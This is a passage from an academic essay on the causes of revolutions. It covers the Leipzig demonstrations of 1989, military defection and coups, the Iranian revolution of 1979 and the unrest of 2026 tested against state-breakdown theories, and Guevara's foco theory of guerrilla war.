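| Monday in 1989 | Turnout | Growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | |
| 2 October | 20,000 | 4 times |
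| 9 October | 70,000 | 3.5 times |
| 16 October | 120,000 | 1.7 times |
| 23 October | 250,000 | 2.1 times |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 | 1.2 times, over two weeks |

The Berlin Wall fell three days after the November peak, and East Germany ceased to exist the following October.

In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann analyses all 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991. She interprets them as an informational cascade, in which each person learns from what others have already done. A large march showed people who had stayed at home that many others also thought badly of the government, and some of those people joined the next week. On this view, a crowd matters most when it is bigger than people expected. Lohmann thinks the marches gradually died out because people learned less and less from them.

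Lohmann's explanation differs a little from Kuran's. As *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) points out, Kuran's citizens are under pressure to conform, so they switch sides when the balance of pressure changes. Lohmann's citizens learn something about the government itself.

The turnout figures fit both explanations, but they also fit a simpler one: people came because the police had not shot anyone the week before. Even the rapid early growth doesn't show which explanation is right, because the police had already held back on 25 September. Other things were changing too. Tens of thousands of East Germans had fled through neighbouring countries that summer, and the Soviet Union no longer seemed willing to rescue the government. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned on 18 October, and turnout then doubled.

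The years before 1989 are better evidence that persuasion depends on circumstances. The church had held Monday prayers for peace for seven years without setting off a mass movement. The prayers kept a small group of critics together, but the flight to the West and the change in Soviet policy probably made many others more willing to join them.

In late 1990, the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and two colleagues surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig to find out why people had marched. Many said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp thought such people overestimate their influence, and that this is why they protest when they could leave it to others. Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded, which may well have changed what they remembered believing.

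She also shows that people don't have to overestimate their influence to take part. In her example, ten people can overthrow a government if at least three of them revolt. Each knows what she would lose by revolting, and she joins if the chance that her participation decides the outcome is worth that loss. Lohmann finds three situations in which everyone's guesses about the others turn out to be correct. In the first, nobody revolts. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6 percent, and the revolt succeeds less than once in 200 tries. In the third, that probability is about 28 percent, and the revolt succeeds more than half the time.

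Only the expectations differ among the three situations; the government and the costs are the same. This helps the voluntarist case, since a leader who could change what people expect might not need a crisis. But the model does not show how anyone could convince all ten people at once.

### Why soldiers obey, and when they stop

Soldiers face a more dangerous version of the same problem. A soldier who refuses an order alone can expect a court-martial or worse, but if the whole garrison refuses, there may be nobody left to punish it.

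In Petrograd, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators on 26 February 1917. The next morning they refused to do it again and killed their captain. Their lives now depended on other soldiers joining them, so they went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out more regiments, and tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied by nightfall. Kuran notes that the soldiers were recent recruits, closer in mood to the civilians than the tsar's usual regiments, which were at the front, and that the revolutionary groups had concentrated on winning over the troops rather than arming the crowds.

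Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) applies similar reasoning to coups. Singh interviewed participants in Ghana's many coup attempts, and he argues that most officers want above all to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting their comrades. An officer who prefers the government may still join a coup if he thinks everyone else will. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, and they often seize the radio station before they have defeated anyone. A broadcast reaches all the barracks at once, and every officer knows that the others have heard it too.

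Governments can use the same method. In February 1981, civil guards held Spain's parliament at gunpoint and a general in Valencia put tanks on the streets, while other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos then appeared on television in uniform and said he opposed the coup. It collapsed within hours, although he had probably changed few officers' political opinions.

Singh finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones. Generals can call meetings and give orders through the normal chain of command, so other officers are more likely to expect them to win. Rank is a structural advantage that works by affecting expectations.

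Soldiers facing a crowd also have to consider whether they are willing to shoot civilians. Zoltan Barany, in *How Armies Respond to Revolutions and Why* (2016), examines the army, the state it serves, the society around it and the influence of foreign countries. The factors that he and other scholars use to predict loyalty include:

- **Recruitment.** Conscripts who come from the same towns as the protesters are more likely to refuse than soldiers from a minority group that depends on the ruler.
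- **Unity.** An army is easier to split if its elite units get better pay and equipment than the rest, or if junior officers resent the generals.
- **Treatment.** Soldiers are more likely to defend a government that pays and promotes them fairly.
- **Past violence.** Officers who have killed civilians for the government may fear trial under a new one.
- **Foreign support.** Commanders are more willing to hold out if a powerful ally backs the government.

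Revolutionaries cannot change most of these during a few weeks of protest. But persuasion can change what soldiers believe about the crowd and about each other, which is why Ayatollah Khomeini told his followers not to attack the shah's troops. Soldiers have less reason to fear a peaceful crowd, and a conscript can learn from a conversation at a barricade that the next company has doubts too.

Beijing in 1989 shows how a government can prevent this. When troops first entered the city in May, residents surrounded their trucks, brought them food and talked to them, and the columns withdrew. The commander of the 38th Army refused to lead his troops against the protesters, but the leadership replaced him and brought in units from other parts of the country. On the night of 3–4 June the army opened fire and killed at least several hundred people. The students and residents were skilled at winning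 over soldiers, but the party faction that wanted force had prevailed and still had other units to use.

The cases of the Leipzig police and the Petrograd garrison don't show that kindness to soldiers works everywhere, because in both cities the government had weak allies or poorly chosen troops, and its leaders hesitated. Persuasion probably matters most when an army is already divided, because a few refusals can then show many soldiers that others are willing to refuse.

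### Can the model forecast anything?

The most common objection to threshold models is that they can explain any surprise afterward but can't predict one beforehand. If a protest grows, enough people must have had low thresholds, and if it fizzles, there must have been a gap in the thresholds, but nobody has measured them in either case.

*Crisis, Disengagement, and Structural Realignment* (2026) uses a threshold model to describe support for radical parties in Germany. The model can reproduce the rise after the migration crisis of 2015 and the dip in 2021, but the paper states that its numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of the party system. *Coupled catastrophes* (2014), which extends Kuran's model to several countries, states that models based on preferences and identity are hard to check against real data. Such models are easy to simulate, though. *What Cascade Theories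 Don’t Tell Us* (2012) criticizes commentators for going from Granovetter's simple model to sweeping claims about "Facebook revolutions" and losing important things along the way.

Kuran has a partial answer. If people hide their opinions, revolutions should surprise even those with the most at stake, and he collects evidence that they do. Speaking in Switzerland in early 1917, Lenin predicted that his own generation would not live to see Russia's revolution. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorder but "nothing serious". After a revolution, historians find its causes easily, because people talk about their old grievances once it is safe, and some exaggerate them to look like early opponents of the fallen government.

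This is evidence that observers misjudge governments, but it is weaker evidence for Kuran's explanation. Ambassadors might also be surprised because revolutions are rare and depend on accidents. A better test would measure hidden opinion directly. Researchers can, for example, give people a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with, so that nobody has to admit to a dangerous view. If half the respondents get a list with one extra statement about the ruler, the difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. But this method doesn't measure people's thresholds, and small gaps between thresholds decide the outcome.

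Researchers could more realistically test the general patterns that the model implies. If Kuran is right, uprisings should often follow a loosening of repression, and not just a rise in hardship. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes a different testable claim, that people revolt only after a sudden loss large enough to notice. It argues that slow declines never produce a revolutionary moment, however large their total. Even a large shock creates only a temporary opening, because people get used to their losses. If the shock is eight times the smallest one that would matter, and people get used to half of the remaining loss every 1.4 to 3.1 years, the opening lasts four to nine years. This conflicts with Goldstone's view that pressure builds slowly over decades, unless that pressure works mainly by making sudden shocks more likely.

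Armies may be easier to forecast than crowds. Researchers can find out who commands the units near the capital, where the recruits come from and whether the state has paid them. Barany thinks analysts who know these things can make an informed guess, and sometimes a confident prediction, about how an army will respond to an uprising. But in early 1917 nearly everyone thought the Petrograd garrison was reliable. They knew the soldiers were unhappy, but soldiers had been unhappy before and had still obeyed.

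A reliable forecast could also change the outcome. If a respected institute announced that a government was close to tipping, Kuran notes, the announcement could start a revolution or alert the government in time to prevent one.

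## Iran in 1979 and in 2026: two tests of state-breakdown theory

Kuran expected revolutions to surprise even the people best placed to predict them, and Iran's revolution of 1978–79 did. In the autumn of 1978 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, would stay in power for another ten years, according to Endeavors (2008), a University of North Carolina magazine. He fled about a hundred days later. Two well-known scholars may have made the opposite mistake in January 2026, when they wrote that the Islamic Republic, which replaced the shah's government, met nearly all the conditions for a revolution. It was still in power that April.

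The shah's fall tests whether a revolution needs a state crisis, because the movement against him was capable and his state looked strong in 1978. The Iranian state's survival in 2026 tests whether a crisis is enough, because the state was in severe trouble but the protesters had little organization.

### Why the shah should have survived

Almost none of the causes in Skocpol's theory were present in Iran. The shah had not lost a war, and the United States, the strongest country in the world, was his ally. He did not depend on a landed upper class for taxes, because oil largely funded his government and his land reform of the 1960s had broken up many of the big estates. Most peasants stayed out of the revolution. The historian Ervand Abrahamian writes in *Structural Causes of the Iranian Revolution* that the shah's army had 400,000 men and was the world's fifth largest, with the most modern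 weapons that oil money could buy.

The protests grew slowly. In January 1978 police in Qom shot at religious students protesting a newspaper's attack on Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric living in exile. Shi'a Muslims hold mourning ceremonies forty days after a death, and activists turned these into new protests, some of which led to more deaths and mourning. On 8 September soldiers fired on a crowd in Tehran. That autumn, strikes shut down much of the economy, including the oil fields.

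The shah appointed a military government in November. On 10 and 11 December more than 10 percent of the population marched against him, according to Yee's 2010 review of Charles Kurzman's book *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*. Iran had about 36 million people, so there were roughly nine marchers for every soldier. The shah left on 16 January 1979, and Khomeini returned two weeks later. Abrahamian notes that the opposition used extensive force only in the last three days, when guerrillas attacked the elite Imperial Guard. On 11 February the army's commanders declared themselves neutral.

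### Skocpol's answer

Skocpol responded in a 1982 article, *Rentier state and Shi'a Islam in the Iranian Revolution*. She accepted that Iran had gone through a social revolution by her own definition. She had earlier borrowed the motto that revolutions are not made, but she conceded that if any revolution had ever been "deliberately 'made'" by a mass movement, it was this one (quoted in *Skocpol on the 1979 revolution in Iran*).

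Skocpol kept her approach. She pointed out that she had never claimed to have a theory for all times and places, and she argued that Iran could still be explained by how the state was connected to social classes and to the world economy. Iran was a rentier state, meaning its government lived on income from a resource it sold abroad and had little need to tax its own people. Such a government doesn't have to bargain with landowners or merchants, but they also have little reason to defend it.

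Skocpol argued that the old quarters of Iran's cities, which she called "urban communal enclaves", took the place of the peasant villages in her theory. Their centre was the bazaar, a district of shops, workshops and mosques. Bazaar merchants had their own money and long-standing ties to the clergy, so they could support strikers and resist together. These ties were older than the shah's dynasty. Nikki Keddie's *Iranian Revolutions in Comparative Perspective* lists a mass rebellion against a British tobacco concession in 1890–92 and a constitutional revolution in 1905–11. Merchants and clerics were prominent in both.

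Shi'a Islam gave these communities a network of preachers and a shared set of stories and symbols. The central story is the death of Husayn, the Prophet's grandson, who refused to submit to a ruler he considered unjust. Skocpol thought religion could help people make a revolution deliberately, but only if the state was already vulnerable and its opponents had solidarity, independence and money of their own.

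State vulnerability is still a condition in Skocpol's revised theory, but it now comes from oil instead of war. This explains fairly well why so few people defended the shah, but it explains the timing less well, because Iran had been a rentier state for years. Yee points out that other countries had oil booms and busts without a revolution. Her argument also needs evidence that the shah's government was weak before the protests began, and Kurzman thought there was very little.

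### Four signs of weakness

*Structural Opportunity and Perceived Opportunity in Social-Movement Theory* (Kurzman 1996) distinguishes structural opportunity, which exists when the state is vulnerable to popular pressure, from perceived opportunity, which exists when people believe protest can succeed, whether or not the state is weak. The two usually occur together, and when both are present before a revolution, we can't tell which one mattered. Kurzman argued that in Iran before the 1979 revolution, only perceived opportunity was present.

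He looked at four signs of weakness that scholars often cite. *Institutional Opportunity or Perceived Opportunity?* (Memar 2014), a Persian-language review of his argument, sets out his answer to each.

By one account, the shah's reforms drove away his supporters. Land reform hurt the landowners, price controls hurt the bazaar merchants, and secular courts and schools took work away from the clergy. Kurzman replied that few of the clergy followed Khomeini before the revolution, though they had the clearest reason to hate the shah, and that some senior clerics tried to restrain the protesters. Leading merchants and intellectuals wanted to keep the monarchy but reform it. Until late 1978, workers mostly asked for a larger share of profits. The reforms had also created new supporters, including a much larger army and a class of industrialists who depended on state credit.

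American policy does not fit the claim that foreign pressure stopped the shah from using force. Jimmy Carter campaigned for the US presidency in 1976 on human rights, but he never carried out his threat to reduce support for Iran. Two days after the shooting in Tehran in September 1978, he telephoned the shah to promise continued support. When the shah appointed the military government in November, American officials approved and shipped riot equipment that they had held back for months on human-rights grounds.

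The state is also supposed to have been paralysed because the shah made every important decision himself, and in 1978 he was ill with cancer and seemed depressed. Kurzman accepted that the shah refused to order a massacre. The shah rejected proposals to kill a hundred thousand people, bomb Qom and execute 700 clerics. But his forces regularly shot at demonstrators and arrested nearly every well-known opponent at least once. They also occupied striking workplaces and forced people back to work in the oil fields, power stations and telephone exchanges.

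Lastly, critics say the shah encouraged his opponents by alternating between concessions and repression. Kurzman answered that advisers to rulers have recommended this mixture for centuries, including Kautilya in ancient India and Machiavelli in Italy. Two leading studies of Iran written before the revolution treated the same mixture as a normal part of the shah's rule.

Kurzman's answers are strongest on foreign pressure and lost support, where he can cite Carter's actions and most clerics' inaction. They are weaker on paralysis, because security forces can arrest strikers even when their commander has no idea how to end the strikes. Yee notes that soldiers could force strikers back to work only temporarily, because they could not be everywhere at once.

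### What the protesters were watching

Kurzman thought Iranians came to believe that protest could succeed because of the size of the opposition, not because the state looked weak. Iran refused him a visa in 1989, so he interviewed more than a hundred Iranian traders, tourists and other visitors in Istanbul. One man said he had gone only to look at a demonstration, but joined when he saw how many people were there. Kurzman compared these interviews with memoirs, leaflets, American embassy papers and, from 1999, published files of the shah's secret police.

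The chronology supports Kurzman. In 1977 the shah relaxed his repression a little, and liberals responded by publishing pamphlets and holding meetings. Khomeini called for rebellion that year too, but few people answered him. In late November the secret police cracked down, and the liberals fell silent. The Islamists began to organize their protests after this crackdown. The usual theory, which Kurzman compares to a pressure cooker letting out steam where someone has lifted the lid, expects protest where repression has eased.

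Kurzman (2004) reports in *Can Understanding Undermine Explanation?* that Iranians went on fearing the state almost until the day it fell. Khomeini's Revolutionary Council in Tehran kept no minutes, in case the government recovered. In October 1978 the liberal leader Mehdi Bazargan visited Khomeini near Paris and urged him to accept the shah's offer of free elections. Khomeini refused and assured him that victory was near. Bazargan thought Khomeini was ignoring obvious difficulties, but soon joined him.

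Kurzman thought that people like Bazargan had changed their opinions, not simply stopped hiding them, as Kuran's theory suggests. Bazargan said in September that he did not believe religious scholars could run a government, and in October he supported one who intended to. Other evidence fits Kuran's theory better. Endeavors describes shopkeepers who put Khomeini's picture in their windows because they were afraid that young revolutionaries would break the glass. They were falsifying their preferences too, but in favour of the opposition.

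Kurzman also doubted Skocpol's claims about religion. Radicals could not use most mosques at first, because senior clerics feared the government and kept protesters away. The radicals took over the mosques during 1978, so the network that Skocpol credited was partly a result of the movement. Activists also adapted religious customs to their purposes, holding public mourning ceremonies for ordinary people, whereas earlier ones had been for prominent figures. Some men who had promised to die for the cause told Kurzman that they ran when the troops came.

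His interviews have the same weakness as the Leipzig survey, because people already knew who had won when they answered. The hundred people he interviewed in Istanbul were also not a representative sample of Iranians. But the police files and the council's practice of not keeping minutes date from the revolution itself, and both show people acting as though the state was still dangerous.

A bigger problem is that fear of the state does not show that the state was strong. The shah's army could have been fragile all along without any marcher knowing it. Kurzman's evidence therefore explains why people joined the protests, but not why the soldiers didn't stop them.

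Kurzman concluded that no explanation of the revolution could succeed. He argued that explaining an event means showing that we would have expected it if we had known certain facts beforehand, and that Iranians themselves did not know what they were going to do. This goes too far, because an event can have an explanation that its participants don't know. An engineer may be able to find out why traffic has stopped even if the drivers don't know. Kurzman also offered an explanation himself when he argued that people joined because they expected others to join.

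### What the structural theorists can reply

Economic trouble came before the protests. After oil prices rose sharply in 1973, the government quickly spent the new revenue, and prices in the cities soared. In 1977 a new prime minister, Jamshid Amuzegar, cut spending, and the building industry suffered. But an earlier recession, in 1975–76, had not led to a revolt. The poor migrants who worked on building sites were slow to join the protests, while students and fairly prosperous merchants were among the first. The downturn may have weakened support for the shah, but it was mild compared with the crises in France in 1789 and Russia in 1917.

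The shah's hesitation is better evidence for the structural side. When he appointed a military government in November, he also went on television to tell Iranians that he had heard the voice of their revolution. Concessions and threats can work together if people expect to be rewarded for going home and punished for continuing to protest. By apologizing to protesters while sending soldiers against them, the shah gave them reason to think that more protest would win more concessions.

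American officials also contradicted each other. The ambassador, William Sullivan, came to think that the shah might fall and that the United States should talk to his opponents, while Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, wanted a crackdown. *When Encouragement Turns to Abandonment* (Nasri, 2026) cites an article in *World Politics* arguing that Washington's "conflicting signals" confused the shah and weakened his inner circle. This is consistent with Kurzman's point that Carter kept promising support, since the shah could have doubted the promises.

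The strongest structural explanation is probably that the shah's government depended too much on him. He had designed it to prevent coups, so his generals reported to him and had little practice in acting together. Such a government works while its ruler is decisive, but in 1978 the shah was ill and uncertain, and the generals gave up less than four weeks after he left the country. Scholars could have seen the dependence beforehand because it was structural, but his illness was bad luck, and his refusal to kill many more people was a choice.

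Still, the dates count against the view that a state must be breaking down before a revolution can succeed. Mass protests began in January 1978. The strikes that cut off the government's oil money came that autumn, and the army held together until February 1979. The movement itself caused much of the breakdown. Khomeini's calls in 1977 went unanswered, which suggests that persuasion alone could not have caused it, and that activists first had to gather crowds large enough for others to notice.

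### The forecast of January 2026

Protests began in Tehran's Grand Bazaar in late December 2025, after the currency collapsed and prices jumped, and spread to universities and other cities. Goldstone and Karim Sadjadpour, an Iran specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in *The Atlantic* that the country might be on the verge of a counterrevolution (*Is the Iranian Regime About to Collapse?*, 2026). They wrote that, for the first time since 1979, Iran met nearly all of the five conditions Goldstone had earlier identified for a successful revolution.

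| Condition | What Iran had in January 2026 | What was missing or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal crisis | Inflation above 50 percent, and 70 percent for food; the currency had lost over 80 percent of its value in a year | Whether the state could still pay its security forces |
| Divided elites | Every living former president silenced or sidelined; merchants and technocrats alienated | The security forces were united |
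| Diverse opposition coalition | Workers, women, merchants and ethnic minorities had all protested in the past decade | They rarely acted together |
| Convincing narrative of resistance | Nationalism, and a demand for a "normal life" | Disagreement about what should replace the regime |
| Favourable international environment | Allies in Syria and Venezuela had fallen; Israel and the United States had bombed Iran in June 2025 | Whether anyone would help the protesters |

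In the same weeks, Brookings' *The new Iranian revolution has begun* (2026) also described the unrest as "something resembling a revolution". By contrast, New Lines Magazine's *Iran Is Not on the Brink of Revolution* (2026) argued that the regime had entered a long decline, in which most people no longer believed in it but few expected a new order to replace it.

US President Donald Trump wrote on 2 January that the United States was "locked and loaded" to rescue the protesters. From 8 January the government cut off nearly all internet access, and the killing peaked that day and the next. On 13 January Trump urged Iranians to keep protesting and told them help was on its way, but none came that month. The regime used militiamen from Iraq, Pakistan and Afghanistan, which Nasri takes as a sign that it was short of loyal Iranian forces.

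Estimates of the death toll vary widely. New Lines Magazine wrote of hundreds killed, and Nasri of thousands. Iran Prism's *Iran Today* (2026), an unsigned web page, cites about 7,000 deaths verified by HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency, and an unverified upper estimate of 36,000. The blackout makes these figures hard to check, but the crackdown was clearly among the deadliest in the Islamic Republic's history.

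On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a large bombing campaign that killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989. Iran retaliated against Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and tried to close the Strait of Hormuz. On 8 March the regime named Khamenei's son Mojtaba as the new supreme leader. The Islamic Republic was still in power in April.

### Why the regime survived

Goldstone and Sadjadpour had themselves identified the main obstacle, which was that the security forces were the only elite group still united. They thought the regime would fall if the commanders of those forces turned against it. No senior commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the clerical regime, had broken with Khamenei, although Israel had killed nearly two dozen senior Guards. The commanders stood to lose their wealth from the Guards' businesses, and perhaps their lives.

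The contrast with 1979 supports this explanation. The shah's generals gave up within a month of his departure, whereas the Islamic Republic replaced a dead leader in eight days during a war. It had institutions that could choose a successor and commanders who needed one. It was also willing to kill far more people than the shah was. In *What's Keeping the Iranian Regime in Power—for Now* (Miller, Sadjadpour and Wright, 2026), Sadjadpour says the regime hardly governs any longer and is "set up not to collapse". In *Iran's coming reckoning*, Namazi (2026) describes its strategy as killing enough people quickly enough to frighten everyone else.

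The opposition's weakness in 2026 is harder to judge, though disagreement about the future is probably a poor explanation. New Lines Magazine emphasizes that Iranians had no shared vision of what should come next, but neither did the coalition of 1978. Its liberals, communists and clerics agreed on little except that the shah should go, and several groups expected to outmanoeuvre Khomeini afterwards. Khomeini helped keep them together by saying little about clerical rule and promising to step back. This vagueness was an advantage, as it had been in France in 1789.

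Lack of organization is a better explanation. Many protesters supported Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son, who had lived in exile for 47 years. Khomeini had been in exile too, but he had a council in Tehran and allies among preachers and merchants. Goldstone and Sadjadpour thought Pahlavi had not yet built an organization inside Iran strong enough to win. They also thought he had trouble winning over officials because some of his supporters openly wanted an absolute monarchy.

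Perceived opportunity may also have been missing. The New Republic's *Size, Fear, Anger, Repression, and More* put the crowds at perhaps tens of thousands, although Sadjadpour thought the total across the country was probably in the millions. The blackout hid the killing and made it harder for people in one city to learn that other cities were protesting. If Kurzman is right that people join when they see many others joining, this would have kept some people from joining. Iranians in 1978 had no internet, but they could see huge marches in their own streets over many months, whereas the crackdown of 2026 ended the protests within weeks.

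Iran may also have met fewer of the conditions than the January article claimed. High inflation makes people poor, but a government falls when it can't pay the people who protect it, and the Guards had their own businesses. Iran's isolation hurt the regime without necessarily helping its opponents. Trump's promises may have made things worse for them, since he encouraged people to take risks and then left them unprotected. A stricter test would require that the soldiers were going unpaid and that a foreign government had committed itself to act.

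AGSI, an institute that studies the Gulf, describes Goldstone's five conditions as necessary and sufficient. On that reading, a country that meets only four should not have a revolution, so the regime's survival is no evidence against the theory. But meeting "nearly all five" is then a weak warning, because a country can stay one condition short for decades. The forecast was useful mainly because it specified the missing condition in advance.

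Iran in 2026 is clearer evidence against the idea that a severe crisis is enough for a revolution to succeed. Its economy was in much worse shape than the shah's had been, and it had suffered the foreign defeats that Skocpol's theory begins with. The war also helped the regime somewhat. New Lines Magazine argues that foreign attacks often strengthen the security services of ageing dictatorships, and Nasri thinks the bombing may have reinforced the government's claim that foreign powers did not care about Iranians.

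Nasri still sees a possible split between the regular army and the Revolutionary Guards. In March, Iran International, an opposition news channel based abroad, reported disputes between them over ammunition, supplies and the evacuation of the wounded. If the army did turn on the Guards, that would support the structural theory, because a foreign war would have divided the security forces after protest had failed to do so.

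## Can a small group create the conditions itself? Guevara's foco and its record

In Iran in 2026, the event that seemed likeliest to divide the security forces was a foreign war, which the protesters had not started. Marxists argued for much of the twentieth century about whether revolutionaries have to wait for events like that. In 1915 Lenin, in *The Collapse of the Second International*, argued that they do. He listed three signs of a "revolutionary situation":

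- The rulers can no longer rule in the old way, and a crisis among them lets popular anger out.
- The poor suffer more than usual.
- For these two reasons, people who normally put up with their treatment become politically active.

Lenin wrote that these changes do not depend on the will of any party or even any class, and that revolution is "as a general rule" impossible without them. His "revolutionary situation" does not require a rival government, as Tilly's does, so it is closer to an opening.

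Lenin did not think a revolutionary situation was enough to produce a revolution. By his count, Russia had one in 1859–61 and another in 1879–80, and Germany had one in the 1860s, but nobody was strong enough to use them. He insisted that a government never falls unless somebody topples it. He therefore thought socialists had a duty to tell people that the situation existed and to build organizations suited to it.

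Lenin's signs of a revolutionary situation are easy to find, which makes his rule hard to refute. In 1915 he saw them in most of the advanced countries of Europe, but few of them had revolutions in the next few years.

### The claim that fighting creates the conditions

Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor, fought under Fidel Castro in the war that overthrew the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista at the start of 1959. A year later, in *Guerrilla Warfare*, Guevara drew three lessons from the victory: popular forces can defeat an army, the fighting in the poorer countries of the Americas should take place in the countryside, and revolutionaries need not wait for all the conditions for revolution to exist, because "the insurrection can create them."

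In Spanish he wrote that it is "not always" necessary to wait. Some English translations drop the "always", but Guevara (1963) kept it when he repeated the lesson in a later essay, where he also wrote that guerrilla war is impossible without the support of peasants and workers. A guerrilla band therefore needs popular support at the start, and its fighting is also supposed to produce that support. Both can be true if the band begins with a little support and gains more, but strengthening an existing condition is a smaller achievement than creating a missing one.

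Guevara also widened the claim over time. He wrote his 1960 book mainly about Caribbean-style dictatorships, and in it he advised against starting a guerrilla war where a government had won some kind of vote and kept up an appearance of legality. His later essays extended the method to governments that claimed to be democratic.

The French philosopher Régis Debray turned the idea into a doctrine after spending much of 1966 in Cuba, where he interviewed Castro and other veterans. *Revolution in the Revolution?* (Debray, 1967) calls the guerrilla band's centre of operations a foco. Debray thought the old debates about the right conditions for an insurrection were left over from 1917 and useless in Latin America. Governments had already destroyed several focos in Guatemala and defeated rebels in Venezuela, but he described these losses as minor and urged persistence. His examples were Simón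 Bolívar, whom the Spanish drove out of South America five times in four years, and Castro, who failed in 1953 and came close to disaster in 1956.

Both men eventually won, so we cannot infer from their careers how often persistence works. Bolívar also benefited from a crisis he did not cause, Napoleon's 1808 invasion of Spain.

Debray wanted the guerrillas to lead the political party because he thought fighting turns people into revolutionaries. Silva, in *Los Errores de la Teoría del "Foco"*, disputes this with the example of Venezuela's Communist Party. Its members fought, especially in 1963 and 1964, but by Castro's own account they later gave up the struggle and turned to reform, so fighting alone had evidently not kept them committed.

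### What each step requires

The foco theory is a chain of three steps:

1. A small band attacks the army and survives, which shows peasants that the state can be hurt.
2. The army punishes villagers as well as rebels, and the villagers turn against the government.
3. Villagers feed, inform and join the band, which grows until the army or its backers give up.

The first step works only if people hear about the attacks and already dislike the government. Peasants who are fairly content will see the attacks as a danger to themselves.

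For the second, the government has to hurt people who aren't rebels. An army that can identify the rebels, or a president who gives out land, does not make many new enemies. Villagers also have to blame the government for the soldiers' violence, rather than the rebels who drew the soldiers there.

The third step requires that angry villagers have somewhere to go. The Chinese Communists had an army large enough to protect such villagers, but a band of fifty guerrillas cannot protect a village.

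### Cuba and Bolivia

Batista took power in Cuba in a 1952 coup, shortly before an election he was likely to lose. In April 1956 a group of his officers plotted to remove him. Castro landed with his 82 men that December, and soldiers killed, captured or scattered all but about twenty of them. So the first signs of a split in the army came before the foco existed.

The guerrillas were also not the only rebels. The lecture outline *Che Guevara and guerrilla warfare* lists two facts that contradict Guevara's lessons: Batista's regime was weak, and insurgents in the cities struck the most powerful blows against it. The United States stopped sending Batista arms in March 1958.

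The foco still helped bring down Batista's weak regime, though Guevara could not fairly claim that it had caused the weakness. In the summer of 1958 a few hundred guerrillas held off an offensive by a much larger army, after which many soldiers lost the will to fight. Without guerrillas in the mountains, Batista might have lasted longer or handed power to another general.

Bolivia was a harder test. It had already had a revolution in 1952, and the new government had given land to the peasants. President René Barrientos, a general elected in 1966, spoke Quechua, a major peasant language, and was allied with the peasant unions. Guevara arrived that November and gathered about fifty fighters in a thinly populated area. The leader of the Bolivian Communist Party would not support him unless he gave up command, and Guevara refused.

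His band won its first clashes, but he complained in his diary month after month that no peasants were joining, and some villagers informed the army. In June 1967 soldiers killed at least twenty people in the tin-mining camps, where some workers had expressed sympathy with the guerrillas. The theory depends on this kind of repression, but the miners were hundreds of kilometres away and had no practical way to join. Soldiers captured Guevara in October and shot him the next day.

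Guevara's defenders blame his defeat on his choice of region and the party's refusal to help, and both probably hurt him. But if a foco needs a favourable region, discontented peasants and a friendly party, it depends on many of the conditions it was meant to create. The theory remained influential on the Latin American left until about 1970, and Debray later revised it, according to the Swedish editors' note in Sader's *Latinamerika* (1968).

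### The other attempts

Wickham-Crowley (2013), in *Two “Waves” of Guerrilla-Movement Organizing in Latin America, 1956–1990*, finds that rebels across Latin America began to imitate Cuba within a year of Castro's victory. Most of them failed. Fewer but much larger movements developed in the 1970s, and he thinks long, patient organizing explains their strength better than Cuba's example does.

In a 1992 book he compared these movements to find out why a few of them won. He concluded that guerrillas took power only if they had strong peasant support and substantial military strength, and faced what he called a patrimonial praetorian regime, a personal dictatorship in which the ruler treats the state and its army as his own property. Few groups are tied to such a ruler, so businessmen and moderate politicians can join the rebels against him. Washington then tends to stop supporting him.

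| Peasant support for the guerrillas | Personal dictatorship | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | Cuba in 1959, Nicaragua in 1979 | Guerrillas took power |
| Strong | No | Colombia, Guatemala, Venezuela, El Salvador, Peru in the 1980s | Government held on |
| Weak or none | No | Bolivia, Argentina and Peru in the 1960s, Brazil and Mexico in the 1970s | Government held on |
| Weak or none | Yes | Nicaragua in 1958–63, Haiti, Paraguay, Panama under Manuel Noriega | No revolution |

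El Salvador's guerrillas were among the strongest in the region but did not win, which supports the claim that a movement needs a vulnerable state. The same family ruled Nicaragua in 1960 and 1979, but the early rebels were too weak to threaten it, so a vulnerable state was not enough on its own either.

American support matters less than one might expect. All the elected governments and military juntas that faced well-supported guerrillas survived, including those that lost American support.

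The comparison cannot show which of the conditions mattered most, though, because the only two victories, in Cuba and Nicaragua, had all of them. Wickham-Crowley also gives revolutionaries more credit than the table suggests, since he thinks the guerrillas' broad alliance helped cause the loss of American support for the regime.

### Revealing discontent or creating it

An armed group might also persuade people without changing what they think of the government. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, builds a model of this. Each citizen knows how much she dislikes the government but has to guess how others feel. An armed group, which he calls a vanguard, then carries out attacks. It relies on the population for shelter, recruits and information, so the violence it manages depends partly on how many people sympathize:

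violence = the vanguard's effort + average discontent + luck

Citizens know roughly how much effort to expect from the revolutionaries. They subtract the violence that effort would produce from the violence they see, and treat the remainder as a clue to other people's discontent.

Suppose a citizen's own discontent is 7 and she has always thought the average was about 4. If the violence suggests an average of 10, and she trusts all three clues equally, her new estimate is (7 + 4 + 10) ÷ 3 = 7. If it suggests an average of 1, her new estimate is (7 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 4. She dislikes the government equally in both cases, but she is more willing to join a revolt in the first because she expects more people to join.

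At one critical level, slightly more violence than people expected can move a country from no protest to a mass uprising, which resembles what Guevara hoped for. But a feeble campaign has the opposite effect, and the two are equally likely in the model. The vanguard cannot fool people by trying harder, because they already expect it to try hard. It fights anyway, because a public that expected attacks and saw few would conclude that hardly anyone opposed the government.

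Venezuela may be an example of a vanguard revealing its own weakness. In December 1963 the guerrillas threatened voters in the presidential election, but more than 90 percent of those registered turned out.

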